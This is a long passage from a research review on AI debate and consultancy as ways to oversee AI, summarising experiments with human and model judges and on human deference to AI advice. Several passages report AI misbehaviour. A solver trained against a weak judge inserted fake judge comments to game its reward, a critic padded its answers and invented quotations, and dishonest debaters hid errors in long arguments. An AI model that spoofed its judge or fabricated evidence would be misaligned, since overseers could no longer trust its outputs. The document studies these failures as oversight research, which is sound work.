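Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, tested how easily bad arguments sway people, though not in mathematics. In the study, 369 people each read a debate between two language models about which of two suspects was guilty in a detective story. In most of the debates, the researchers had rewritten one side's speeches to exploit a bias, for example by adding jargon, length or logical fallacies. They rewrote the right side as often as the wrong side, and the rewriting shifted verdicts towards the rewritten side by an average of 8.6 percentage points. Fallacies alone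 shifted verdicts by an estimated 7.1 points, but the confidence interval ran from −3.9 to 18.0, so the study doesn't show that people overlook fallacies in particular. The researchers also kept only rewrites that had swayed at least one of six model judges, so ordinary bad arguments may sway people less.

Judges in this experiment were right 63% of the time when the truthful side spoke first and 41% when it spoke second. Liu and colleagues attribute the difference to speaking order, but they used only four stories and never varied the order within a story, so it could come from the stories. Overall, judges seem to have done little better than guessing, even though every debate included a case against the real culprit. The task was deliberately hard, because the other suspect was the innocent character whom readers most often accused.

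Debate also makes the presence of an objection less informative. In the worked example for critiques, the critic named a false error in only 40% of correct solutions, so an objection was some evidence of a mistake. In a debate, one adviser objects to every solution (*f* = 1), so the presence of an objection is no longer evidence. If judges still accept 40% of false objections and nothing else changes, the hit rate stays at 78%, but the false-alarm rate rises from 25% to 40% and balanced accuracy falls from 76.5% to 69%. To make up for this, the defence has to help judges dismiss false objections. If it cuts the share of false objections they accept from 40% to 20%, but also cuts the share of real ones they accept from 90% to 80%, balanced accuracy recovers to 75.5%. Even a fairly good defence may therefore only bring judges back to about the accuracy they would have with a good critic alone.

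### Debates judged by people

The first experiments found no benefit to judges. In *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions*, Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022) asked people who knew a long text to write convincing arguments for the right answer and for a wrong answer to questions about it. The arguments did not help judges who had not read the whole text pick the right answer. *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions*, from the same year, added a round of counter-arguments, and judges again performed about as well without the arguments as with them. Neither experiment involved mathematics or AI-generated arguments.

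Michael, Mahdi and colleagues got a better result in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023). The advisers could read and quote the story, but the judges could not read it. When people argued for opposing answers, judges were right 84% of the time, compared with 74% when they questioned a single human consultant. Consultants who argued for the wrong answer deceived their judges 40% of the time. When AI models gave the arguments, debate had no advantage over consultancy, and judges were right after 78% of debates and 80% of consultancies. Michael and colleagues partly blame the AI debaters' poor use of evidence. The models quoted the story less than half as densely as people did, and 35% of what they quoted repeated earlier quotations, compared with 3% in human debates.

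*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) used stronger debaters. GPT-4-Turbo wrote 16 versions of each argument, and a second model picked the most persuasive. The debates were about science-fiction stories of roughly 7,000 tokens (words or parts of words) and ran for three rounds, with at most 150 words per argument. A program marked each quotation as verified if it matched the story. The researchers started with 30 judges and kept 21, based on their agreement with one another and the quality of their explanations. These judges were right 88% of the time with debate, 78% with consultancy and 60% with only the question and the two possible answers. Judges who could also question the debaters did no better than those who only read the transcript.

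People who can read the stories answer at least 89% of such questions correctly, so debate made these judges nearly as accurate as reading would have. Most of their remaining mistakes occurred because the debater defending the right answer argued weakly, usually with badly chosen quotations. Khan and colleagues also found support for the claim that truth is easier to defend, although with a model as judge. More persuasive debaters had a larger advantage when they argued for the right answer, so accuracy rose. More persuasive consultants lowered accuracy, because the extra skill helped them most when they argued for the wrong answer.

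Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, used factual claims about COVID-19 instead of stories. Of their 68 participants, half had mainstream views of the disease and half had sceptical views. In each session, a participant judged a claim, questioned either two GPT-4o debaters or one GPT-4o consultant over three rounds, and then judged the claim again. Both the debaters and the consultant had reference sources to cite. Accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1% in the 448 debate sessions and fell from 61.4% to 60.0% in the 448 consultancy sessions.

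A single adviser helped so little because judges often sided with it even when it was wrong. In the consultancy sessions, judges were right about 84% of the time when the consultant defended the truth and about 37% of the time when it defended a falsehood. Judges who started with the right answer abandoned it half the time when the consultant argued against it. Adding a second adviser most clearly helped people with mainstream views, who were right 71.1% of the time with debate and 56.0% with consultancy. For sceptics, the difference was 4.7 points and could be due to chance.

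The debaters in Carro and colleagues' study had no private text or sources, which in one respect makes it closer to mathematics. The share of judges who were right rose from 41.3% to 57.6% after they read a debate about a scientific or technological development, and fell from 51.3% to 48.8% in the consultancy condition. The gain from debate is statistically significant but easy to overrate. Judges started below 50% partly because the researchers had balanced the groups so that about half the participants held a false general belief that pointed to the wrong statement. If the debate had only made judges unsure, so that they guessed, their accuracy would still have risen to about 50%. The percentages imply 92 judges, 53 of whom were right after the debate, which is not significantly better than guessing. Other participants discussed the debate in small groups afterwards, and their accuracy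 barely changed, from 63.0% before the discussion to 62.2% after.

| Experiment | Subject | Who argued | No arguments | One adviser | Two advisers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michael and colleagues | Hidden story | People | | 74% | 84% |
| Michael and colleagues | Hidden story | AI | | 80% | 78% |
| Khan and colleagues | Hidden story | AI | 60% | 78% | 88% |
| Rahman and colleagues | COVID-19 claims | AI | 61–63% | 60.0% | 70.1% |
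| Carro and colleagues | Science and technology | AI | 41–51% | 48.8% | 57.6% |

The figures for "no arguments" in the last two rows are the judges' own first answers. In four of the five rows, judges did about nine or ten points better with two advisers than with one. But one adviser is a weak baseline, and an annotator who checks mathematics could work without any, so the gain over no arguments matters more. That gain was 28 points when the judges had no access to the story, but only 7 points for COVID-19 claims, which people could already judge with some success. People who judge grade-school solutions start at around 80%, which leaves even less room for improvement.

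### Quotations and calculations

Judges learn something new from a verified quotation, and they know that it is real. This helps explain why even a single adviser raised accuracy from 60% to 78% in the experiment by Khan and colleagues. The adviser defended the wrong answer half the time, but whichever answer it defended, it had to reveal parts of the story. In a debate, if one side quotes a passage misleadingly, the opponent can quote the next line.

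Quotations have no exact counterpart in mathematics. Quoting the line about packs of 12 may draw the judge's attention to it but adds no information. A calculator can confirm that 40 × 0.75 = 30, but not whether that is the right calculation.

Khan and colleagues limit their conclusions to debates in which the advisers can supply verified evidence, and suggest that debates about mathematics may need other tools, such as simulators. They worry that without verification, an adviser could invent a different story in which its answer is correct. In mathematics the judge can read the actual problem, but an adviser can still invent a theorem or misstate a real one.

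The closest equivalent to a verified quotation may be a proof step checked by a proof assistant such as Lean, a program that checks every step of a proof written in a formal language. Two debaters who disagreed about a step could submit it to the program, but someone would still have to decide whether the formal version matched the original problem. If a debater translated the cost of the pens as 40/12 × 9, the program would confirm that this equals $30. The judge would still have to notice that the translation repeats the mistake of allowing a third of a pack.

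### Two arguments and a conversation

In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) asked whether arguments for both answers help people who can already question a model. Talking to the model without those arguments is a form of open consultancy, here with a model that is usually right. The experiment used human judges and AI-generated arguments but included no mathematics.

The researchers recruited 192 people through Prolific and gave each of them four questions, one each on contract law, evidence law, surgery and the grammar of Lojban, an invented language. Each question had two possible answers. The researchers had put every question to the model beforehand and chosen the sets so that it was right on exactly three of each person's four. Participants first gave their own answer as a probability. Half of them then read two model-written arguments, one for each answer. Everyone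 could then question GPT-3.5 for as long as they liked before giving a final probability. The median time was about seven minutes per question. (The paper names GPT-4 as the source of the arguments and GPT-3.5 as the model in the chat, but elsewhere treats the two as one model.)

| | Correct answers | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| People before any help | 55% | 51–58% |
| People after the chat alone | 69% | 65–73% |
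| People after both arguments and the chat | 73% | 69–77% |
| Model alone | 75% | |

The model helped people a good deal, but they would have done at least as well by always accepting its original answer. People who only had the chat were significantly less accurate than the model, while people who also read the arguments were not. However, the planned tests comparing the two groups' accuracy (69% and 73%) found no significant difference, so these results don't show that the arguments helped. Half the participants knew they could earn a £6 bonus for good questioning, but this made no detectable difference.

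The arguments also made people's probability estimates slightly worse. The average Brier score was 0.376 with the arguments and 0.329 without. Recchia and colleagues attribute this to deference, because people who had not read the arguments agreed more confidently with the model, which was right three times out of four.

The most encouraging result was that people who had read both arguments were more accurate on the questions the model had got wrong than people who had not (*p* < 0.001). Each of the 192 participants had one such question, and 72 (37.5%) answered it correctly. If the arguments made no difference where the model was right, the overall four-point gain came entirely from the quarter of questions where it was wrong. The gain on those questions would then be about 16 points, from roughly 30% without the arguments to 45% with them.

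There are two reasons not to rely on this result. The researchers had not planned the analysis before they saw the data, and each group answered only 96 of these questions. A 16-point difference between groups of that size would normally give a *p*-value of about 0.02. The true difference was therefore probably larger, in which case the arguments must have slightly reduced people's accuracy where the model was right.

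Recchia and colleagues report no loss of accuracy where the model was right, but their experiment was too small to rule out a loss of two or three points. A small loss would fit another finding, that people who had read the arguments moved less towards the model's answer in general. This may only mean that they were more willing to reject its answers, right or wrong. A planned test of whether the arguments made people more selective about when to follow the model found no significant effect (*p* = 0.48).

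Not all of the 72 correct answers show good judgement, either. In 20 cases, the model had given the wrong answer beforehand but argued for the right one during the chat. In 40 others, people caught the model contradicting itself or pieced the answer together from several questions. The remaining 12 involved slips, an outside source, prior knowledge or no useful information. The 2026 version of *Confirmation Bias* calls the experiment preliminary, and its description of the experiment gives the overall percentages but not the result for questions the model got wrong.

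### Flaws that neither side can find

An honest debater may know that a conclusion is false but be unable to say which step is wrong. In *Debate update* (2020), Barnes and Christiano call this the problem of obfuscated arguments. They had run debates between people, with human judges, and had closed several loopholes, including ambiguity. In the pen problem, for example, a debater could claim that a pen costs 75 cents and, when challenged, reply that they only meant the average price within a pack. Cross-examination can force the debater to choose a meaning earlier.

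According to BlueDot's *Debate Update*, an audio version of the post, a dishonest debater can often construct a long argument with a fatal error that is very hard to find. The debater may not know where the error is either. The researchers found no fix for this problem.

Suppose, for example, that a debater claims a certain 600-digit number is prime. It divides the possible factors into ten ranges and claims that none of them contains a factor. The honest debater has run a quick test that shows the number is not prime, but the test doesn't reveal the factors, and finding them could take impractically long. At least one of the ten claims must be false, but the honest debater can't tell which. If it picks a range at random, its opponent can split that range into ten smaller ones, and so on. If only one range in each set of ten contains a factor, the chance of picking correctly three times in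 a row is one in a thousand.

The honest debater could instead explain the quick test, which works if the judge understands it. If the judge doesn't, the debater can only insist that there must be an error somewhere. A dishonest debater can say the same about a correct proof, so a judge who accepts that reply would have to reject correct proofs too.

The pen solution has two steps, so nobody can hide an error in it this way. The problem becomes serious for long proofs, which are also the ones people most need help with.

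Later protocols are designed to remove the need to find the error. AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, explains that in earlier protocols, where debaters repeatedly break a problem into smaller ones, a dishonest debater can with little effort set its opponent a problem that is very hard to solve. Carro and colleagues mention prover-estimator debate, a theoretical answer from 2025. One debater, the prover, breaks the claim into smaller claims. The other, the estimator, gives each a probability of being true and does not have to identify the false one. The prover then chooses a probability to dispute, and the debate continues with that smaller claim.

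In the prime-number example, the estimator could say that each range has a 90% chance of containing no factor, and that the chance of all ten containing none is zero. A dishonest prover who doesn't know where the factor is can't show that any of these estimates is wrong. The proof that honesty wins requires the argument to be stable, which roughly means that small changes in the probabilities must not change the conclusion. Long mathematical proofs may not be stable, because a small doubt about each of several hundred steps adds up to a large doubt about the result. The protocol is theoretical, so its proof provides no evidence about how well people would judge such debates.

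### Judging one step at a time

Another way to handle long arguments is to divide them among many judges. Ought, a research organisation, tested this in 2020 with claims about Roger Ebert's film reviews. People wrote and judged all the arguments, none of which involved mathematics.

An expert read a review and wrote a claim about it that was almost certainly true or almost certainly false. The expert supported the claim with smaller claims, and each of those with quotations from the review. A second expert added quotations to undermine each step of the resulting tree. Judges then saw a single step and estimated how likely it was to hold. Some judged whether the quotations supported a smaller claim. Others assumed that the smaller claims were true and judged whether the main claim followed. If the judges' combined estimate for any step was too low, the whole tree failed.

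Ought analysed 49 trees, 24 with true main claims and 25 with false ones. With the best settings, accuracy was 69% for trees with smaller claims, 65% for trees with only quotations, and 55% for claims without evidence. The researchers chose these settings separately for each kind of tree, after seeing the results. For trees with smaller claims, other reasonable settings gave 59% and 55%. Judges' estimates for the same step varied widely, so the outcome depended heavily on how the researchers combined them.

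In one of those settings, judges accepted nine false claims, and in eight of those cases they had not noticed that a crucial piece of evidence was missing. The second expert often couldn't help, because the rules allowed only quotations as rebuttals, and no quotation states that a conclusion doesn't follow. Missing steps in mathematics are difficult for the same reason. A judge who sees only the second step of the pen solution has to decide whether Maya pays $30 if she needs 3.33 packs at $9 each, and will probably agree that she does. Only someone who compares 3.33 packs with what the shop sells would see the error.

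Rejecting a solution because of its weakest step also means rejecting more correct solutions as solutions get longer. If judges independently accept each correct step 95% of the time, a correct solution with five steps passes 77% of the time, and one with twenty steps passes 36%. Ought avoided some of these wrong rejections by setting a low threshold for accepting a step, but this let weak steps through. An experimenter who divided a long proof this way would need either very reliable judges or a second check of every rejected step.

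## Mathematical debates judged by models

In existing debates about mathematics, the judge is a language model, usually a weaker one than the debaters. Researchers use models mainly because they cost less than human judges. Kenton and colleagues made about five million model calls to test nine tasks. Carro and colleagues analysed 507 verdicts from people and more than 75,000 from models.

An experimenter can also show a model judge the same solution with and without arguments, which would not work with a person, because the model keeps no memory between trials. The experimenter can choose how much weaker the judge is than the debaters, whereas it is much harder to recruit people who are slightly worse at mathematics than a given model.

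### Grade-school problems in 2024

For GSM8K, Kenton and colleagues had Gemini 1.0 Pro write 32 short programs for each problem. They picked one program with the right answer and one with a wrong answer, and the judge had to choose between them. This is easier than judging a single solution. If one program for the pen problem rounds 3.33 up to 4 and the other doesn't, the judge can find the error by comparing them.

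Two copies of Gemini 1.5 Pro debated for three rounds, with up to 150 words per turn. The table compares judging after a debate with judging without any arguments, for the five text-only tasks in which the judge could see all the text. Each task had 128 questions. GSM8K was the math task, and the other four covered logic, science and general knowledge.

| Judge | Accuracy with debate, compared with no arguments |
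|---|---|
| Gemma 7B | Lower |
| GPT-3.5 | Higher (*p* = 0.037) |
| Gemini 1.0 Pro | No significant difference (*p* = 0.1) |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | Lower |

The one gain is weak evidence because its *p*-value of 0.037 is not significant after correcting for four comparisons. Debate, however, beat consultancy on these tasks. Reducing the debate from three rounds to one made no significant difference, and more persuasive debaters did not clearly make the judge more accurate.

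Kenton and colleagues also read some of the debates that Gemini 1.5 Pro had misjudged. In 11 of the 12 about logic puzzles, the judge had made a logical error, often after the losing debater had correctly pointed out the flaw in the other side's argument.

A replication later in 2024 used only GSM8K, with 100 wrong answers and supporting reasoning that were generated for the study. Seven models, from Llama 2 7B to Claude 3.5 Sonnet, served as debaters, and Llama 2 7B, Llama 3 8B, GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o were the judges. Each side made one argument. Debate was only slightly better than consultancy and not consistently better than giving the judge no arguments. Judges were no more accurate when the debaters were more persuasive.

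These results are now history. Every model involved is obsolete, and current models solve nearly all such problems.

### Advisers with a calculator

In *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms*, Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery (2025) widened the gap between adviser and judge by giving only the adviser a calculator. They used 100 GSM8K problems, with GPT-4o mini as the judge. The advisers were Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.5 Haiku, each with and without the calculator, and DeepSeek-V3 without it.

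Their measure, the *agent score difference*, is an adviser's score for defending the right answer minus its score for defending the wrong one. The score rises with the judge's confidence in the adviser's answer. If the difference is zero, an adviser scores as well by lying as by telling the truth.

| Protocol | Agent score difference |
|---|---|
| No arguments | 1.24 |
| One argument, for one answer | 1.23 |
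| Consultancy, with questions from the judge | 0.28 to 0.37 |
| Debate, in four versions | 1.37 to 1.42 |

The scores for debate and for no arguments can be converted into the average probability the judge gave the right answer. If the judge gives the right answer a probability *p*, the difference in Brier scores is 2*p*² − 2(1 − *p*)² = 4*p* − 2. The average probability was therefore about 81% without arguments and 84% to 86% with debate. This gain is small and comes from 100 problems and a single judge.

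Consultancy, in which the judge can question a consultant, did far worse than a single argument without questions. Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues suggest that talking to the consultant made the judge easier to manipulate. But the instructions also differed, since only the consultant was told that its arguments didn't have to be correct.

The calculator probably mattered little, because Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues had asked for wrong answers based on misunderstandings instead of arithmetic slips.

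Unlike the 2024 replication, this experiment found that arguing for the right answer brought a larger advantage when debaters were stronger. That trend comes partly from how the experiment measured strength and advantage. A debater's strength is its expected score, which is calculated from the same judge's probabilities as the agent score difference. When two copies of a model debate, both numbers rise if the judge assigns a higher probability to the right answer. The replication measured strength by how often each model beat the others, so its result is harder to dismiss.

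### Competition problems in 2026

In *When does debate help a weak judge?*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) moved to competition problems. One model writes a solution, and a critic (a copy of the same model) decides whether to agree with it. A smaller model then judges the solution. Because the critic can agree, this setup is closer to the critiques discussed earlier than to a debate between assigned opponents.

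The scores below are macro-F1, the average of one F1 score for rejecting wrong solutions and another for accepting correct ones. For rejections, F1 combines the share of wrong solutions that the judge rejects with the share of its rejections that are right.

| Advisers and judge | Problems | Solution only | Solution and critic's first speech | Full consultancy | Full debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
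| Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | 738 | 0.641 | 0.709 | 0.535 | 0.690 |
| gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | 721 | 0.750 | 0.727 | 0.682 | 0.746 |
| Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | 745 | 0.625 | 0.625 | 0.541 | 0.575 |

Full debate beat full consultancy in all three rows, but it beat the solution alone only in the first. Letting the solver keep defending its solution made the judge worse in every row. Much of debate's apparent advantage therefore comes from offsetting the harm of consultancy, even though this consultant always defended its own answer. The rounds of debate after the critic's first speech did not consistently help the judge.

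A reader objected that macro-F1 favours judges who divide their verdicts evenly, even if they are guessing. Elasky and colleagues responded by reporting balanced accuracy. Debate beat consultancy on that measure by 6.3 points in the first row and 5.8 in the second, while its 2.3-point lead in the third could be due to chance. They didn't report balanced accuracy for the solution alone, so that less favourable comparison still depends on macro-F1.

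They conclude that a critic helps if it is better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones and the judge checks the critic's claims. The weaker judges often summarised the critic's points without testing them. Even the stronger Qwen judge relied heavily on the critic. Its recall (the share of cases it identified correctly) was 0.875 when the critic was right and 0.466 when the critic was wrong. The problems that mislead a critic are probably harder for the judge too, so deference does not explain the whole drop.

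### Debaters trained to win

In those experiments, researchers only prompted the models to argue. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* trained a model from the Gemini 2.5 Flash family on problems similar to those on the American Invitational Mathematics Examination. A weaker judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, provided the reward. It could solve 66.7% of the validation problems on its own.

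Without a critic, the solver learned to fool the judge, for example by inserting comments that seemed to come from the judge. This trick appeared in about 90% of its solutions when training was 30% complete. The judge's verdicts became less accurate, and the solver's accuracy fell. A critic trained alongside the solver largely prevented this. The solver's accuracy peaked at 74.7% with a critic and 72.6% without one, compared with 77.3% when the reward came from an answer key.

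In early runs without a word limit, the critic also learned to exploit the judge, winning almost every debate by writing at length. The researchers fixed this with limits of up to 150 words, but these prevented the critic from fully explaining subtle errors.

They also weakened the judge by turning off its private reasoning and limiting its reply to fewer than fifty words, so that it probably couldn't solve the problems itself. Its verdicts then remained most accurate when the solver could answer the critic, less accurate with a critic alone, and least accurate with neither. This is the clearest evidence in mathematics that a second round can help. But the arguments were poor. When the solver couldn't reply, the critic routinely invented quotations from the solution, and the judge often accepted them.

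### Equal models that pool their answers

In some systems called "debate", several models of similar ability discuss a problem and settle on an answer, with no weaker judge. The discussion improves the group's own answer, so a good result shows that the group is accurate, but not that its arguments would help someone who understands less.

Sun, Xu and colleagues, in *When Wrong Answers Look Right*, built such a system for checking competition mathematics. (The lead author is not the Sun of the VAIR experiment.) Five models with different roles examine a proposed answer and exchange arguments for up to five rounds. They accept the answer only if they find evidence that it is right, so failing to refute it isn't enough.

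The test used 195 variants of 58 problems from competitions such as the International Mathematical Olympiad and the Putnam. Of the answers a single model accepted, 55.1% were correct, compared with 92.5% for the five-model system. The system also reduced the number of wrong answers accepted by a factor of 8.3. If the percentages and this reduction cover the same answers, the system accepted about a fifth more correct answers too, so the improvement did not come only from stricter judging.

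Repeated checking produced part of the improvement, and the rule about positive evidence and the different roles produced most of the rest. Pooled debate is known to have this problem. Kenton and colleagues cite a 2023 finding that, on reasoning tasks, it did no better than a majority vote of the same number of answers.

Discussion can also spread mistakes. When Carro and colleagues had three copies of Claude Sonnet 4 deliberate after reading a debate, copies in the minority changed their answer 25.1% of the time and copies in the majority 8.2%. Copies with the right answer abandoned it more often than copies with the wrong answer switched to it. But in seven-judge panels made up of five different models, deliberation raised accuracy from 58.3% to 64.3%. These debates were about science and technology, but the same risk applies to a group of copies checking the pen solution. If most copies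 overlook that packs are sold whole, a copy that accounted for this may change its answer to match theirs.

### Whether model judges predict people

Carro and colleagues gave people and models debates from the same set, so their study is the best available test of using models in place of human judges, though it includes no mathematics.

| Judge | Right before the debate | Right after the debate |
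|---|---|---|
| People | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| GPT-5.2 | 84.8% | 90.4% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% | 84.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 78.9% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 72.3% | 47.5% |

The changes for people, GPT-5.2 and Gemma are statistically significant, but the others could be due to chance. An experimenter would have predicted serious harm from debate after testing only Gemma, but a modest benefit after testing only GPT-5.2.

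The comparison is unfair because the models could already answer most of the questions correctly, while about half the people began with a false belief. Carro and colleagues tried to correct for this by instructing half the model judges to hold the false belief. After the debate, accuracy rose significantly for GPT-4o (from 53.8% to 60.9%) and Gemini 2.5 Pro (from 50.3% to 60.1%), but not for the other three commercial models. When instructed to hold the false belief, Claude Sonnet 4 was right 13.1% of the time before the debate and 8.1% after it. It may have ignored the evidence mainly because it was following that instruction.

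Debate tends to work better than consultancy for both human and model judges. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* notes this pattern across several experiments in which consultants are wrong half the time. That comparison is the most favorable to debate, but Michael and colleagues found no advantage for debate even there when AI models advised their human judges.

Mathematics gives more specific reasons to expect human and model judges to differ. Models seem to prefer text by related models. In the 2024 replication, the GPT-3.5 judge sided most often with the GPT-3.5 debater, and the Llama 2 7B judge with Llama 2 13B. This preference can't favour either side when both debaters are copies of one model. But related models may also miss the same mistakes, and all of Elasky and colleagues' judges came from the same family as their advisers. A person is more likely to notice a mistake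 that the whole family makes, but less likely to follow an argument that comes easily to a model.

A judge that can solve the problem also needs arguments less. Flash-Lite could solve two-thirds of its competition problems, far more than most adults could. The gap is smaller on grade-school problems, because people can solve most of those too. The version of Flash-Lite that couldn't reason privately is probably a better stand-in for a person who can't solve the problem, and it is encouraging that rebuttals helped it. Models also make their own kinds of mistakes, such as accepting bad steps because the final answer matches theirs.

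Models read almost instantly. A debate with three rounds and 150 words per turn runs to 900 words, which takes a person nearly four minutes to read at 240 words a minute. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) warns that a debate could grow too long for a person to follow. Long critiques swayed the model judge in the training experiment. They might also sway a person, or the person might stop reading.

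Some weaknesses of model judges are unlikely to affect people. For example, a comment that pretends to be from the judge can confuse a model, because the model receives its instructions and the solution as one stream of text, but a person knows what they wrote. So a failed debate with a model judge doesn't show that people would fail in the same way.

Debates judged by models are more informative about the advisers than about how people would judge. Measuring how often a critic finds the real error (*h* in the earlier model of critiques) and how often it invents one (*f*) does not require a judge. The other two quantities, *a* and *b*, are how often judges believe real and false objections. The model judges here believed some invented quotations and ignored some correct refutations, and there is no good reason to assume that people would do either at the same rate.

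## Telling better checking from deference to the AI

Following advice that is usually right improves a person's score, even if they never read the reasons. Suppose a person answers two-option questions, knows 40% of the answers and guesses the rest. Half of the guesses are right, so the person scores 70%. An AI also scores 70%, both on the questions the person knows and on the rest. If the person takes the AI's answer instead of guessing, they score 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.7 = 82%.

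That is 12 points better than either alone, although nobody has evaluated an argument. The overall figure also hides a loss.

| | Person alone | Person who defers when unsure |
|---|---|---|
| AI right (70% of questions) | 70% | 100% |
| AI wrong (30% of questions) | 70% | 40% |
| All questions | 70% | 82% |

Someone who really checked the AI's answers could also score 82% with a worse AI. If the AI is right 60% of the time, they would reach that score by catching a quarter of its errors on the questions they don't know and never rejecting a right answer.

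Measuring sensitivity (*d'*) doesn't distinguish better checking from deference. If the questions ask whether solutions are correct, and the AI is equally accurate on correct and wrong ones, deference raises the hit rate from 70% to 82% and lowers the false-alarm rate from 30% to 18%. This raises *d'* from 1.05 to 1.83. Such a rise rules out a general shift towards rejecting solutions as the explanation, but not deference.

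If *k* is the share of answers a person knows and *m* is the AI's accuracy, a person who defers to the AI only when they don't know the answer beats the AI alone by *k*(1 − *m*). They still accept every mistake the AI makes on the questions they don't know. With an AI that is right 95% of the time, the advantage falls from 12 points to 2. If the problems are also hard enough that the person knows only 5% of the answers, the advantage is a quarter of a point.

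### Chatting with a model in 2022

Bowman and colleagues found that people who chatted with a language model, a 52-billion-parameter Anthropic assistant, did better on two question-answering tasks than the model alone or people without it. One task used four-option exam questions from MMLU, ranging from high-school to professional level. The other used questions from QuALITY about stories of some 5,000 words, and participants had five minutes per question. Some MMLU questions involved mathematics, but the paper gives no separate results for them, and participants chose answers instead of judging solutions.

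| | Exam questions | Story questions |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | 57.2% | 48.6% |
| Model alone, asked directly | 57.2% | 59.2% |
| Model alone, using the best of 20 chains of thought | 65.6% | 66.9% |
| People with the model | 75.4% | 76.8% |

Only four people did each task, answering 100 questions with the model and a different 100 without it. Bowman and colleagues excluded a fifth person from each task, who scored far higher unaided (84% and 89%) than the others and the model. The design requires people who know less than the model, but the exclusions also removed the two people the model was least likely to help. Participants learned the right answer after each question, which could have taught them when to trust the model, but this probably mattered little because their accuracy hardly improved from the first half of the work to the second.

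Deference could explain the whole gain on the exam questions. People who know a share *k* of the answers and guess the rest from four options score *k* + (1 − *k*)/4, so a score of 57.2% implies that they knew about 43%. If they took the model's direct answer to the rest, they would score 0.43 + 0.57 × 0.572, or about 75.6%, close to the actual 75.4%. The close match is partly luck, because the model was probably less accurate on the questions that people didn't know, but people could still have scored near this level without catching any of the model's mistakes.

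Some participants said they checked the model by asking about each option separately and restarting the conversation each time, so that it couldn't repeat itself. Participants learned to trust its facts but not its arithmetic or long chains of reasoning, which a judge of mathematical solutions has to assess.

Recchia and colleagues looked for signs of deference in the transcripts. On exam questions, people sent an average of 4.5 messages before a right answer and 5.6 before a wrong one, and they were most accurate when they sent none. Each extra message was associated with 7% lower odds of being right. A repeat of the experiment with a stronger model showed the same pattern. The researchers suggest that participants often answered from their own knowledge when they could and otherwise deferred to the model. They found no such pattern for questions about the stories, which participants could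 seldom answer from their own knowledge because they had no time to read the stories in full.

The transcripts fit this explanation but don't establish it. People send more messages about hard questions and get more of those questions wrong, so longer conversations could go with more errors even if every message helped. Someone who questioned the model at length about a hard problem may still have done better than if they had accepted its first reply. An experimenter could test this by randomly assigning limits on the number of messages. The 399 conversations also came from only four people, whose habits may be unusual.

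### Twenty minutes of research per question

In their main experiment, Recchia and colleagues gave people much more opportunity to check. (Their smaller experiment, described earlier, tested arguments for both answers.) They recruited 106 British freelancers through Upwork and gave each one 48 two-option questions over several weeks. The questions again covered contract law, evidence law, surgery and Lojban, but not mathematics.

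For each question, participants first gave a probability for each option. They then read GPT-4's answer and its reasons, and gave new probabilities. Finally, they researched the question online for about 20 minutes, without chatbots, and gave probabilities a third time. They knew that GPT-4 was right most of the time. It was right on 36 of the 48 questions. This was open consultancy, since GPT-4 had chosen its own answers.

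About half the participants also received research guidance, a set of six questions to look into, generated by GPT-4. In one example, two Lojban translations differed by a single word, and the guidance gave high priority to looking up the exact meaning of each version. Recchia and colleagues had calculated that 106 participants would give them a 90% chance of detecting a gain of about 8%, or four more right answers out of 48.

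| | With guidance | Without guidance | *p* |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 106 participants | 73% | 74% | 0.19 |
| First wave (67) | 72% | 74% | 0.027 |
| Second wave (39) | 75% | 74% | 0.54 |

The guidance gave no overall benefit. Given the size of the study and the spread of the scores, a true gain of more than about two points is unlikely. GPT-4's answers were 75% correct, so after about 1,700 hours of research, participants were no more accurate than if they had accepted every answer.

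The harm in the first wave is less certain, because Recchia and colleagues hadn't planned to test the waves separately. They also changed the conditions for the second wave, paying participants $15 for each right answer and letting them stop early if further searching seemed pointless.

The quality of the guidance was part of the problem. Experts reviewed the guidance for the twelve questions GPT-4 had answered wrongly and thought only 39% of the suggested questions would help a non-expert find the right answer. Every set of six included at least one useful suggestion, but participants couldn't tell which it was. Compared with people who received no guidance, those who did also moved less towards GPT-4's answer when it was right, and just as far when it was wrong.

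In both groups, confidence in GPT-4's answer rose after the research even when the answer was wrong. It rose more when the answer was right, so people did learn something. One participant who became more confident in a wrong answer explained that there was "no information which specifically disputed the answer provided by AI".

Some of this is reasonable. Suppose research finds a contradiction for half of the wrong answers and a tenth of the right ones. Someone who starts out 75% confident and finds no contradiction should move to 84%, even if the answer is wrong. Someone who does find one should drop to 37.5%. Across all the wrong answers, the log-odds of the AI being right should fall by an average of 0.51. Other rates give a different figure, but evidence that people weigh correctly can't, on average, raise the log-odds of a false claim.

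The participants' log-odds rose, so they probably gave too much weight to findings that agreed with GPT-4. Recchia and colleagues call this confirmation bias. However, the result depends on only twelve wrong answers, and the sources people found on those topics may have been unusually misleading.

### Showing the AI's two likeliest answers

A newer experiment, reported in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026), used a stronger model, GPT-5-mini, and questions on which it had low confidence. People recruited through Prolific answered the questions either unaided or after seeing the model's preferred answer and its next most likely one, each with a short explanation. The results cover 122 questions, with three people per question in each condition.

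| | Unaided | With the two answers | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI right (46 questions) | 43.5% | 60.9% | +17.4 |
| AI wrong (76 questions) | 19.3% | 24.6% | +5.3 |
| All 122 questions | 28.4% | 38.3% | +9.9 |

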